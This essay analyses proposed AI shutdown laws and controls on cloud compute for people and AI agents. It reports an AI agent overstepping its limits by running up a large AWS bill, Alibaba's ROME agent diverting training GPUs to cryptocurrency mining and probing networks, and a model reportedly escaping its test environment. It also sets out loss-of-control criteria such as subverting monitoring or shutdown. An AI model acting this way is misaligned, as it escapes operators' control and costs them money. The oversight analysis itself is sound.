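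**The publisher of open weights** fails the first condition because it operates nothing. Even if a download page counted as a "similar mechanism" to a hosted service, that would satisfy only the second condition. This result makes practical sense because the publisher could not stop copies on other people's machines, even under a government order. A large company hosting the same weights could still be a covered entity. But if ten hosts each earned $60 million from the model, none would meet the revenue condition, even though their combined $600 million would match the revenue of the covered cloud company in the table.

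**The bank** stays outside the bill while only its staff use the model. Giving contractors or a sister company access would raise the question of whether they are third parties, a term the bill does not define. If the bank used the model in a customer chatbot, it would probably meet the second condition too, leaving the question of how much of its revenue came "from" the model. A software company in the same position could more easily qualify. If it earned $800 million from a product built on another company's model, it would be operating a system that incorporates the technology and offering it as a hosted service. It could stop inference only by ceasing to send requests.

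These results might change because the Secretary would have to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. The updates would have to take into account national security, the burden on small businesses and how developers make weights available. They could extend the bill to machine-rental companies or publishers of open weights. The bill exempts anyone who operates a model or offers it to others only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

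### Incidents that would allow an order

The emergency power depends on the definition of a covered incident, which includes interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down, and unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also includes a model concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The Secretary could therefore sometimes act before deaths or large losses occur. The interference need not come from the model, so an employee who deliberately blocked a shutdown might also cause a covered incident.

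The bill gives four examples of loss of control:

- a model behaves contrary to instructions in a high-stakes setting;
- it alters operational rules or safety restrictions without permission;
- it subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it gains access to its own weights without permission.

Obtaining compute is not among the listed examples. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to finish a data-processing job by morning, and it starts 500 extra machines with a valid login. If it had to raise its own quota first, it arguably altered an operational rule, which is one of the examples. If the quota was already high enough, none of the examples clearly applies. The general definition may not cover this either, because the agent was pursuing the goal its operator gave it, though by means nobody had approved.

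The definition's examples follow the word "including", so they do not limit it, and the Secretary could still call the episode a loss of control. The company could challenge that finding, with up to $20 million a day at stake. Adding a fifth example, such as "obtaining computing power without authorisation", would remove most of the doubt.

Another gap is that the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws, and a developer should be free to do this without triggering a federal order. But one reason Lieu's office gives for the bill is an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could argue that this happened during structured testing. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming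 as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the model got out. That answer is weaker because the bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

As its other example, the office says the Commerce Department "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because their hacking capabilities were so advanced. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a dangerous capability would not by itself be a covered incident. The Secretary could have issued an order only if the models had also concealed something, caused serious harm or met one of the other definitions. The bill would create a clearer power than the export law for some emergencies, but the sponsors' two examples do not clearly qualify.

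### SB 1047 and companies that rent out machines

In 2024, both houses of the California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Besides regulating developers, the bill would have imposed duties on companies that rent out machines. These duties would have applied to anyone operating a computing cluster, which the bill defined as a group of closely networked machines able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second.

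When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the cluster's operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train such a model, and keep records. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models the customer controlled. This shutdown requirement would have applied even to the cloud company in the table that only rents out machines and neither trains the model nor sells access to it.

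The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but this covered only the training of a model and the copies and derivatives that the developer controlled. If a developer published its weights and a university ran them on its own servers, a full shutdown would have left the university's copy running. That limit answered a common complaint that no publisher of open weights could guarantee to stop every copy. It also meant that nobody had a duty to be able to stop some copies, because a deployer that ran downloaded weights in its own building would have had no shutdown duty unless it also trained a covered model or rented out a large cluster.

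Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He convened a working group, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 was a "much narrower" bill intended to implement that report (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

According to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53, committee amendments would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but not to have that ability. Over two legislative sessions, California moved from a proposed duty to have a shutdown switch, to a proposed duty to disclose whether one existed, to an enacted law that does not require one.

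### California's proposals of late 2026

Newsom has since moved back towards government shutdown powers. On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that his administration had developed under a September executive order. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI developers and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

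The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the shutdown power as applying to systems that state officials "deem dangerous". That standard is much broader than the federal bill's, which requires an incident to have occurred.

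These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Lawmakers introduced two relevant bills on 7 December.

AB 1 is the broader bill. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, presents it as a stronger version of SB 53. It would let California's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident. These could suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). AB 1 would therefore cover training explicitly, unlike the federal bill's list of capabilities.

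AB 1 applies to companies that train the most advanced models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary on both bills, notes that it would lower SB 53's threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25. Many more developers could qualify, but AB 1 still wouldn't cover a cloud company that trained nothing, even if it earned $600 million from serving somebody else's model. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover that company. Under AB 1, a developer that received a state order might have to ask the cloud company to stop, and would rely on their contract to enforce the request.

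#### SB 27 and limits on research compute

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, concerns granting compute as well as withdrawing it. His office announced the bill in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, giving its aim as keeping AI safety in pace with innovation. The bill would require developers to report publicly each month how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. It would also limit the share of compute that the largest developers use for research.

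Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the limit in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but criticise much of the drafting. The limit would apply to a "very large frontier developer", which has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and, in the past 12 months, spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development, counting compute and staff pay. From 1 April 2027, the bill would cap the percentage of its compute that such a developer could use for that research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank.

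Capping research at a percentage of a developer's computing does not limit the total amount of research computing. Suppose a developer has 2 gigawatts of computing capacity and uses half of it for research, and California sets the cap at 40 per cent. The developer would have to cut its research from 1 gigawatt to 0.8. If it then rented another gigawatt to serve customers, its total would be 3 gigawatts and it could use 1.2 for research, more than before the law. The example uses electrical capacity for simplicity, but SB 27 counts operations. According to Mowshowitz, the pseudonymous commentator Roon likes other parts of SB 27 but worries about using a fractional cap.

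SB 27 would also impose a waiting period, its length also left blank, after a developer last changed a model's weights. During that time the developer could train and evaluate the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate its own frontier research. Because this restricts what a model may do with compute the developer has already granted, approving a number of GPUs would not be enough to comply. The developer would have to record the purpose of each internal job.

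From July 2027 the Office of Emergency Services could also restrict research compute, delay the internal use of models that automate AI research, or require a minimum share of compute for reducing risks. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office would first have to make findings and consider less burdensome options. Breaches could bring fines for each violation and each day, up to $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. Only the state's attorney general could enforce them.

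If SB 27 passed, approving compute inside a very large developer could break the law. A research manager might approve a training run that was within the team's budget but took the company over its percentage limit. Whoever approved large jobs would need an up-to-date total of the company's compute, including machines rented from several cloud providers. The bill does not appear to give those providers a role in approval.

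Verification is weak at first. Lifland and colleagues note that independent checks of the monthly reports would start only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and that the regulator would have no auditing power until then. Each developer could also choose its own method of counting operations, including whichever made its research share look smallest. For rented machines, cloud providers could supply a check that doesn't depend on the developer. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that these providers could probably tell a large training run from inference using the billing records and chip-usage data they already hold. No outside provider holds such records for a developer that owns its machines.

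The 10^25 threshold is a more serious weakness. Because models below it are exempt from both the cap and the waiting period, Lifland and colleagues expect developers to move research onto smaller models, which algorithmic progress keeps improving. They also point out that start-ups could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and that the results might reach the developer. They still think the bill could slow AI development by, "quite optimistically, a year or so". That caveat matters because both of the bill's main numbers are still missing.

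A start on 1 April is ambitious. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the state's legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. Ordinary bills take effect the following January, so meeting the April date would need an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

A bipartisan discussion draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act, would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, Newsweek reports. Nobody has introduced it in Congress yet, but as worded, it would conflict with parts of the Californian bills.

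### Who could order a stop

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three federal bills: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

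Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. The bill would let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Condition | Status in early December 2026 |
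|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the director of CISA | A covered incident has occurred | Introduced in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Regulator in the Commerce Department | The model is dangerous | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Regulator in the Commerce Department | The model is dangerous, or has no approval for release | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Regulator in the Commerce Department | The model is dangerous | Discussion draft |
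| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | In circulation; Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part on state laws |
| AB 1 (California) | Office of Emergency Services | Emergency, such as a critical safety incident | Introduced on 7 December 2026 |
| SB 27 (California) | Office of Emergency Services, which could limit research compute and internal use | Findings, after considering less burdensome options | Introduced on 7 December 2026 |

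The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, will lapse like any other federal bill and have to be reintroduced if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* describes the bill as requiring developers to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment, with penalties if they do not. Because this requirement applies before a model serves its first customer, it would do little for a hospital or bank whose supplier's model began to misbehave a year later.

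California has also seen a more drastic proposal. SB 11, introduced alongside the other two bills, would impose an outright moratorium, according to Mowshowitz.

### The case for and against government orders

The best reason to let a government order a shutdown is that the company running the model may have strong incentives to leave it on. A developer with $2 billion in annual sales loses about $5.5 million each day its model is off, and it would probably have to explain the outage to its customers and investors. It may also sincerely but wrongly believe that it can fix the problem while the model keeps running. A government official doesn't have those sales to protect. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues in the statement from Lieu's office that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Requiring companies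 to maintain that ability would be useful even if the government never ordered a shutdown.

Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is evidence that the idea is popular, but it is little evidence of who should decide when to use it, because a voter could want every model to have an off switch without wanting the Secretary of Homeland Security to control it.

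The main argument against such orders is that officials could issue them by mistake. If the Secretary mistakenly ordered a developer to stop inference on a model used by thousands of businesses, a hospital relying on it would lose the service too. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the developer to notify users only as far as practicable, and the order would stay in force during an appeal. Officials could also misuse the power against a company they disliked. Anthropic's draft would guard against both dangers by requiring proof in court, but gathering evidence of an "imminent" catastrophe takes time, and the incident may be over or much worse before a judge hears the case.

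Mowshowitz, who supports AB 1 and SB 27, says he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively. He now thinks that AI systems could soon begin improving themselves and that the danger of waiting is greater. This is a reasonable way to frame the choice, but it makes the case for SB 27 depend on a forecast, which isn't needed to justify a power to stop a model that is already causing harm.

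A practical weakness of the federal bill is that a company would have up to 15 days after becoming aware of a covered incident to report it, so the Secretary could learn about an emergency two weeks late. AB 1 would require a report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk, which suits an emergency power much better. However, even an hour is a long time for software, and the person who first sees the problem will almost always work for the developer, the deployer or the host.

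A company's own staff should have the authority to cut off computing power first, and an official's order works best as a fallback when the company will not act. The order should go to whoever operates the copies in question. A developer can stop its own service, but an order to the developer would not stop a cloud company's separate service or a bank's downloaded copy unless the cloud company and the bank received orders too.

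A company that might receive an order also has to decide in advance who will carry it out, though the AI Kill Switch Act does not require it to name that person. If the order arrived at night and the engineer on duty had to wake three executives for permission, the company could have the technical capability the bill demands and still leave the model running until morning.

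## Approving compute in cloud accounts, including requests from AI agents

When an engineer requests machines through a cloud account, software usually grants or refuses the request within seconds, without human review. Any human approval therefore usually has to come earlier, when someone sets up the account and its limits.

### From the request to a running machine

Suppose an engineer at an insurance company wants a cluster of GPUs to run a model that summarises claims. The cloud software first checks the engineer's identity. A person signs in, while a program presents a key or a temporary credential. Either way, the check proves only that the requester holds the credential. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes attackers who took access keys from a server belonging to a three-person agency and ran up $14,000 on Claude models in a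 day, when the agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. AWS's software treated the requests as the agency's own because they were made with its keys.

The software then checks permission. Oracle's *Models, Clusters, and Keys* lists the permissions for its generative AI service, including those for dedicated AI clusters, which are machines reserved for one customer. Oracle has four permission levels, and each includes the ones before it.

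| Level | What it allows someone to do with a cluster |
|---|---|
| Inspect | List the clusters |
| Read | See a cluster's details |
| Use | Update a cluster |
| Manage | Create, move or delete a cluster |

By default, only the account's Administrators group has access. An administrator gives others access by writing a one-line policy that names a group, a level of access, a type of resource and a part of the account, which Oracle calls a compartment. A colleague who only needs answers from a model can have "use" access to the chat function, which gives no control over clusters. A broader policy in Oracle's *Getting Access to Generative AI* lets a group manage every generative AI resource in the account. The two policies look similar, but only the broader one lets its holders commit the company to new machines.

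One of Oracle's own examples shows how easily an administrator could confuse permission to create API keys with permission to manage clusters. Under the heading for API keys, which programs use to reach a model, the sample policy gives a group called "GenAIusers" the right to manage clusters. An administrator who copied it to let colleagues create keys would have let them create GPU clusters instead.

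Oracle also grants permission to create and delete clusters at the same level. An engineer on night duty who is given permission to delete a runaway cluster can therefore also create one, unless the administrator writes a narrower rule. Updating a cluster requires only the "use" level, so an administrator should check whether an update can add machines. If it can, people who can't create a cluster could still enlarge one.

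The engineer needs permission to create a cluster, and the quota limits how large it can be. The cloud company sets the quota and decides on requests to raise it without knowing what the insurer's managers have approved, so a quota of 64 GPUs doesn't mean that anybody at the insurer agreed to pay for 64. On AWS, a customer with several accounts can also use a service control policy to block chosen types of large machine in a particular account itself.

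The next control is the budget, a sum of money for a day, week or month. Some budgets stop further spending, but many only send a warning.

A scheduler then finds free machines or makes the request wait. It may also move machines between tasks after they have started. *Let It Flow*, a 2025 technical report, gives an example from the training of ROME, an experimental AI agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the report, the software assigns every GPU to producing practice attempts, moves some to updating the model once there are enough attempts to learn from, and then moves them back. Nobody could approve each move by hand, but nobody needs to, because all the GPUs stay within one approved training run.

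Finally, the machines start, charges begin and the cloud software logs the event. Within minutes, AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, shows which credential was used to start a machine. It doesn't show whether a manager agreed, so the engineer should label the cluster with the approver's name or the number of the approved request. Oracle requires only "read" permission to see the logs of operations in its AI service, so a reviewer can check them without being able to start anything.

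### Limits that block and alerts that report

A blocking limit blocks a request or stops further use, while an alert only sends a message, and the machines keep running until somebody acts on it. The word "budget" can mean either, even within one company's products.

AWS introduced several controls on AI spending in early December 2026. One is Bedrock Gateway. According to 何 (2026) in *AWS 推出全新 AI 控管功能 智慧模型路由助企業大砍半數成本*, it lets an administrator choose which models a user or department may call and set a dollar limit for each. Once the user reaches the limit, the Gateway blocks further calls. Another control is a set of "AI budgets" in AWS's billing software. Control Cloud's *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill* explains that these budgets can block only Bedrock, and only for a whole account. A budget for one user or group sends notifications but doesn't stop the spending, so an administrator who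 wants to cut off one analyst at $500 needs the Gateway.

| AWS control | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Service control policy | Blocks forbidden types of machine | Before the machine starts |
| Quota | Blocks requests above the limit | Before the machine starts |
| Bedrock Gateway limit | Blocks a user's or department's calls to models | Once spending reaches the limit |
| AI budget for an account's Bedrock use | Blocks further use | Within minutes of reaching the limit |
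| AI budget for a user or group | Sends an alert | After spending reaches a threshold |
| CloudTrail alert | Reports that a machine has started | Within minutes |
| Ordinary billing budget | Sends an alert or triggers an action | Using data up to 24 hours old |

Spending can exceed even a budget that blocks further use, because AWS still charges for whatever the account uses in the minutes before the block takes effect. The budgets also reset at midnight UTC. A program with a daily budget of $500 could presumably spend at least $1,000 in half an hour, by using one day's budget just before midnight and the next day's just after.

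The new budget block is also limited to Bedrock's per-token charges. It excludes Bedrock capacity reserved in advance and ordinary rented machines. For rented machines, the customer has to rely on permissions, quotas and the older billing tools, which can lag by up to a day. Magnus Eriksson, a cloud architect who used to work for AWS, complained about that delay in a comment quoted by InfoQ and asked for billing that was at least close to real time. AWS has since provided something like this for Bedrock, where spending now appears within minutes.

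Spending data can also be wrong. On 17 July 2026, a pricing error led AWS to send customers estimated charges of up to $2.5 trillion, according to Dina's *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* (2026). One customer who had spent $0.19 the month before received an estimate of nearly $2.5 billion. AWS found the cause within 90 minutes, but paused its estimates and expected to need until noon the next day to correct them. Customers who relied on the estimates to catch overspending therefore had no reliable figures for most of a day. The error could also have shut down working services if customers had set their machines to stop automatically at a spending limit.

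A quota doesn't have this weakness, because it limits the number of machines and doesn't depend on their price. That makes it a better outer limit for rented machines, with the budget inside it to catch spending on a permitted number of machines that run for too long.

### People, scaling rules and AI agents

When a person asks for compute, the request itself can be the human decision, as long as somebody else agrees to it. If the insurer's engineer has "manage" permission and doesn't need a colleague's approval, the engineer decides alone. That is reasonable for one GPU for an afternoon. But 64 GPUs for a 30-day month, at an illustrative $4 an hour each, would cost about $184,000, and most companies would want a second person to agree to that.

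An automatic scaling rule adds machines when demand rises and removes them when it falls. For example, it might keep the GPUs about 70 per cent busy, using between four and 20 machines. Nobody approves each machine as it is added. The human decision is the maximum, which an engineer may have typed into a configuration file a year earlier without thinking of it as authorising anything. Raising the maximum from 20 to 60 should require the same approval as a request for 40 machines, even though it takes only a small edit to the file.

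A scaling rule responds to load whatever the cause. If a faulty program sends the same question to the model a thousand times, the rule will add machines to answer it. The rule's maximum number of machines also has to fit the quota. With a maximum of 100 and a quota of 64, scaling will fail at 64, most likely during a surge in demand. With a maximum of 20, the rule leaves 44 machines in the quota that other requesters in the account can use.

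An AI agent chooses when to request compute and what to request, which may include the type of machine, how many machines and for how long. Its operator has decided only on the task. Unless somebody has limited what the agent's credential can do, no human has decided how much compute to use.

One solution is to let the agent propose compute without letting it spend money. DevToCash's *Build an AWS Service Quota Agent* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes an agent that checks every AWS account and region a customer has, forecasts which quotas the customer will exhaust, and checks whether the maximums in the scaling rules fit within those quotas. It submits its proposals as a pull request, a suggested change to the configuration that a colleague can read and reject. The only change it can request directly from AWS is a quota increase, which requires approval and cannot exceed a hard cap.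 The cap limits the damage if an approver carelessly accepts an unreasonable request. The guide presents a design and offers no evidence of how well the approvals work in practice.

An agent must also be unable to change its own limits. At Oracle, an agent with permission to manage all generative AI resources could create clusters and API keys for other programs. An agent that only answers questions needs neither power. AWS has started selling a separate service for this problem, called Greenlight. Faisal (2026), in *AWS re:Invent*, describes it as keeping agents within rules that the company writes and the agent cannot alter. Greenlight is still a preview, and existing AWS and Oracle permissions can provide much of the same control over compute.

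Agents that share an account are hard to tell apart on the bill. Control Cloud explains that the model provider charges for tokens by account, so AWS can at first only estimate what each agent has spent. An exact breakdown by identity follows about 24 hours later. InfoQ recommends giving each agent's work its own account. The bill then shows that agent's spending alone, and a rule against large machines can apply to the agent without restricting anyone else.

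### An agent with a $6,531 bill

In May 2026 an AI agent tried to join DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise the technology that connects the internet. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the attempt from within that community. On 9 May the agent posted that its user had asked it to register, connect and build an index of the network. Its deadline was the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

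The operator had authorised a task and handed over a key that, according to InfoQ, gave full access to the AWS account. Nothing in the published reports suggests that the operator approved how many machines the agent could use or how much it could spend. The agent selected five large machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with other services, to scan the network at very high speed. It then deployed the same set-up repeatedly, creating duplicates. Members of the community reckoned that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

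The operator had placed one restriction on the agent. The agent said it needed its user's explicit permission to write code in a shared repository, so it stopped to ask for help with a short registration form. It apparently did not need that permission to start machines.

The agent ran for about a day before its operator noticed charges to a payment card and stopped it. The charges came to $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894. The duplicates and the other services must account for most of the original bill, because five machines alone would have had to cost about $54 an hour each for 24 hours, many times the usual price of a machine that size. A limit on the total would have caught this, but a limit on each request might not have, since every deployment was the same size as the one before.

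The evidence is weaker than the exact figures suggest. Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, points out that everything comes from Lan Tian's account and the operator's own statements, which outsiders cannot check. The operator also asked the community for donations when reporting the bill, and so had a reason to exaggerate it. Still, the model would not have had to behave unusually for an agent with an unrestricted key, a vague task and a deadline to buy far too much compute.

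Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, lists controls that AWS customers already had, including a rule against expensive machine types and an alert whenever a large machine starts. The rule would have refused the agent's first request, and the alert could have reached the operator within minutes. In chat messages that Lan Tian recorded, the operator concluded instead that "next time a better agent is needed".

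### How much can go before anyone notices

A simple formula gives the most that somebody can spend on machines without approval:

**Maximum unapproved spending = (quota − approved machines) × price per hour × hours until detection**

Suppose an account has a quota of 64 GPUs and managers have approved 16, which are already running. If each GPU costs $4 an hour (an illustrative price) and nobody notices extra machines for 12 hours, unapproved spending could reach (64 − 16) × $4 × 12 = $2,304. The table shows how this maximum changes with the quota or the detection time.

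| Quota | Approved | Time until detection | Maximum unapproved spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GPUs | 16 GPUs | 12 hours | $2,304 |
| 24 GPUs | 16 GPUs | 12 hours | $384 |
| 16 GPUs | 16 GPUs | 12 hours | $0 |
| 64 GPUs | 16 GPUs | 15 minutes | $48 |
| 64 GPUs | 16 GPUs | 24 hours | $4,608 |
| 64 GPUs | 16 GPUs | 150 days | $691,200 |

Lowering the quota from 64 GPUs to 24 cuts the possible loss by five-sixths and leaves eight GPUs spare, enough for one more copy of Llama 3.1 405B if each parameter takes one byte. Lowering it to 16 removes the risk but leaves no spare GPUs for a busy day or for starting a replacement before switching off a failed machine.

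Amazon had a case about as long as the one in the last row. *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company spent $1.8 million on a job for Claude that ran 860 per cent over budget and failed. That implies an original budget of roughly $190,000. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nobody noticed for nearly five months. Amazon had a budget, and its AWS business sells tools for enforcing budgets, but evidently none of them stopped this job.

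"Hours until detection" should run until somebody stops the machines. If an alert goes out at 2:15 a.m. and the engineer reads it at 8 a.m., the extra GPUs in the example have cost over $1,100 by then, even though the alert was prompt. A prompt alert limits the cost only if it reaches someone who is awake and has permission to delete machines.

The formula can also understate the loss. AWS applies quotas separately to each region, so an account allowed 64 GPUs in each of four regions can reach 256. If 16 GPUs are approved, the 12-hour loss rises from $2,304 to $11,520. The company can easily reduce this by closing the regions it doesn't use. The formula also excludes charges for network traffic, storage and other services, several of which the DN42 agent used.

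For a managed model service, the customer has to count tokens instead of machines in the formula. The agency whose keys were stolen had no GPUs to count, yet it lost an average of about $583 an hour over the day. It had planned to use Haiku, a small and cheap Claude model, and expected a bill below $100. But its keys gave full access to Bedrock, where AWS had made all models available by default. Restricting the keys to Haiku would have lowered the price per token, and a token limit would have lowered the number of tokens used.

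### Approving each request or setting a standing limit

The simplest rule would be for a person to approve every request for machines. This leaves a clear record and works well for a team that starts a few large training runs a month, but it is too expensive for a team that makes many small requests. If there are 30 requests a day at $20 each, and the approver earns $80 an hour and spends ten minutes on each one, the company pays $400 a day to review $600 of compute.

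The delay may matter more than the approver's time. If a customer-facing service needs ten more machines at 2 a.m. and the approver starts work at 8, users face six hours of slow answers or errors. According to DevToCash, teams rarely hit a quota on a quiet day. Requests for approval also usually arrive when demand has jumped, and the approver is then under the most pressure to say yes.

Approvals may also become automatic. A manager who sees 30 similar requests a day and has never had reason to refuse one will probably stop reading them. The records will then show that a person approved each request, even though nobody considered the amount. Published figures on how often this happens with compute are hard to find, but a company can look for it in its own records. An approver who accepted each of the last 300 requests within a few seconds is unlikely to be weighing them.

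A standing approval avoids most of this, because a person reviews only the requests above the limit. If 27 of the 30 daily requests fall within the limit, the approver can spend 20 minutes on each of the other three and finish in an hour.

Under a standing approval, a requester can stay within a $200 limit per request by making 20 requests for $190 each, deliberately or not. The DN42 agent's repeated deployments had the same effect. Machines can also stay in use after their project has ended, because no new request prompts anyone to review them. The approval should set a total as well as a limit per request, and state a purpose and an end date. For example, the insurer might approve "up to 24 GPUs for the claims model until 31 March", with the quota set to match.

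The formula helps a manager choose how many GPUs to leave spare. A manager who is willing to lose $400 to a mistake, and whose team takes up to 12 hours to notice one, can leave eight GPUs spare at $4 an hour each. Detecting problems faster allows more spare GPUs. If the team could reliably stop unapproved machines within two hours, the manager could leave 50 spare within the same $400 limit.

AI agents should start with lower limits than people, because an agent stuck in a loop can start the same cluster repeatedly all night, while a person will often notice the mistake after the second time. Waiting for approval also matters less for an agent, unless users depend on its work. It makes sense to raise the agent's limit gradually as its requests prove reasonable, and to keep the hard cap in place.

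The standing approval can be more generous for a steady service under a scaling rule, because the rule can only add machines of the type its configuration specifies, and past traffic gives a fair idea of how many it will need.

### ROME and compute used for another purpose

All of these limits control the amount of compute, so they would not have stopped ROME from diverting GPUs that its developers had already approved. The developers trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. During training, ROME could use tools and run code inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain the model's actions.

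The team had authorised the training run, the GPUs assigned to it and the use of tools for the tasks. According to *Let It Flow*, the agent also used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, tried to reach parts of the internal network and opened a connection to an outside machine. None of this was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The measures of training progress had not revealed the problem. The team first suspected a faulty configuration or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred over several training runs with no obvious pattern in their timing. When the team compared the firewall's records with its own, the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.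 The team found in the logs that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic.

That comparison is good evidence against a coincidence, and the developers had little to gain from publishing an embarrassing account of their own model. However, they do not say how much GPU time or money was lost, so the diversion may have been small. Their explanation also leaves it unclear why ROME mined cryptocurrency. They call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of the training, but an instrumental action serves some further goal, and mining cryptocurrency would not help a model to pass a programming test.

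The spending formula would put ROME's unapproved compute at zero, because the machines were within the approved number. A budget might not have caught the diversion either, since the team was paying for the GPUs anyway. Detecting this kind of diversion requires checking what the machines are doing, such as by limiting the outside addresses they can contact or comparing the work a job did with the work it was meant to do. That comparison is possible only if the approval states a purpose.

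The team responded by creating training tasks with hidden security problems, along with examples of how to complete them safely. This may make the model less likely to misbehave, but it doesn't replace the firewall, which detected the mining without relying on what the model had learned.

It is a warning sign when an AI agent obtains or diverts compute without authorisation, even if the bill is small. Extra compute is useful for almost anything an agent might do, including running more copies of a program or continuing a task after its operator thinks it has ended. An agent that has crossed one limit may also have crossed others that were unmonitored. The AI Kill Switch Act's examples of loss of control do not mention obtaining compute, so a company that relies on a legal definition to decide when to worry could miss a case like ROME's.

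Most unexplained machines will have more ordinary causes, such as a forgotten experiment, a scaling rule with too high a maximum or a stolen key. The DN42 agent, as far as anyone can tell, was pursuing its assigned task but bought too much compute for it. A company can deal with that by tightening the agent's limits. ROME used compute for something nobody had assigned, which calls for stopping the run, keeping the logs and finding out what else the agent did before giving it access to machines again.

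The people who first see evidence that an AI agent has used compute without approval may not recognise it. A finance department that finds an odd charge is likely to ask for a refund, and a network team that sees cryptocurrency mining traffic is likely to look for an intruder, as Alibaba's did. Alerts about unapproved compute should also go to somebody who knows which agents are running and has permission to stop them.

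## When an outside company hosts the model

A company that uses another firm's machines shares control of its compute with that firm. The customer decides what to run and how much compute to pay for, and the host can limit, refuse or stop that use. How they divide control depends on whether the customer rents machines and runs the model itself, or buys access to a model that somebody else runs.

### Rented machines

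Suppose the insurance company wants to rent 16 GPUs for its claims model. Nobody at the cloud company considers whether summarising claims is worth 16 GPUs, so a manager at the insurer has to authorise them.

Either company can block an increase, because the insurer has to request more machines and the cloud company has to raise the quota if the request exceeds it. The AWS Customer Agreement (AWS, 2026) forbids customers to use its services in a way intended to avoid fees or quotas, so an engineer who opened extra accounts to get more GPUs could put the insurer in breach. Unless AWS caused the problem by breaking the agreement, the insurer is also responsible for all activity in its account, including activity it didn't authorise, so it would have to pay if a thief used its keys to start 200 GPUs.

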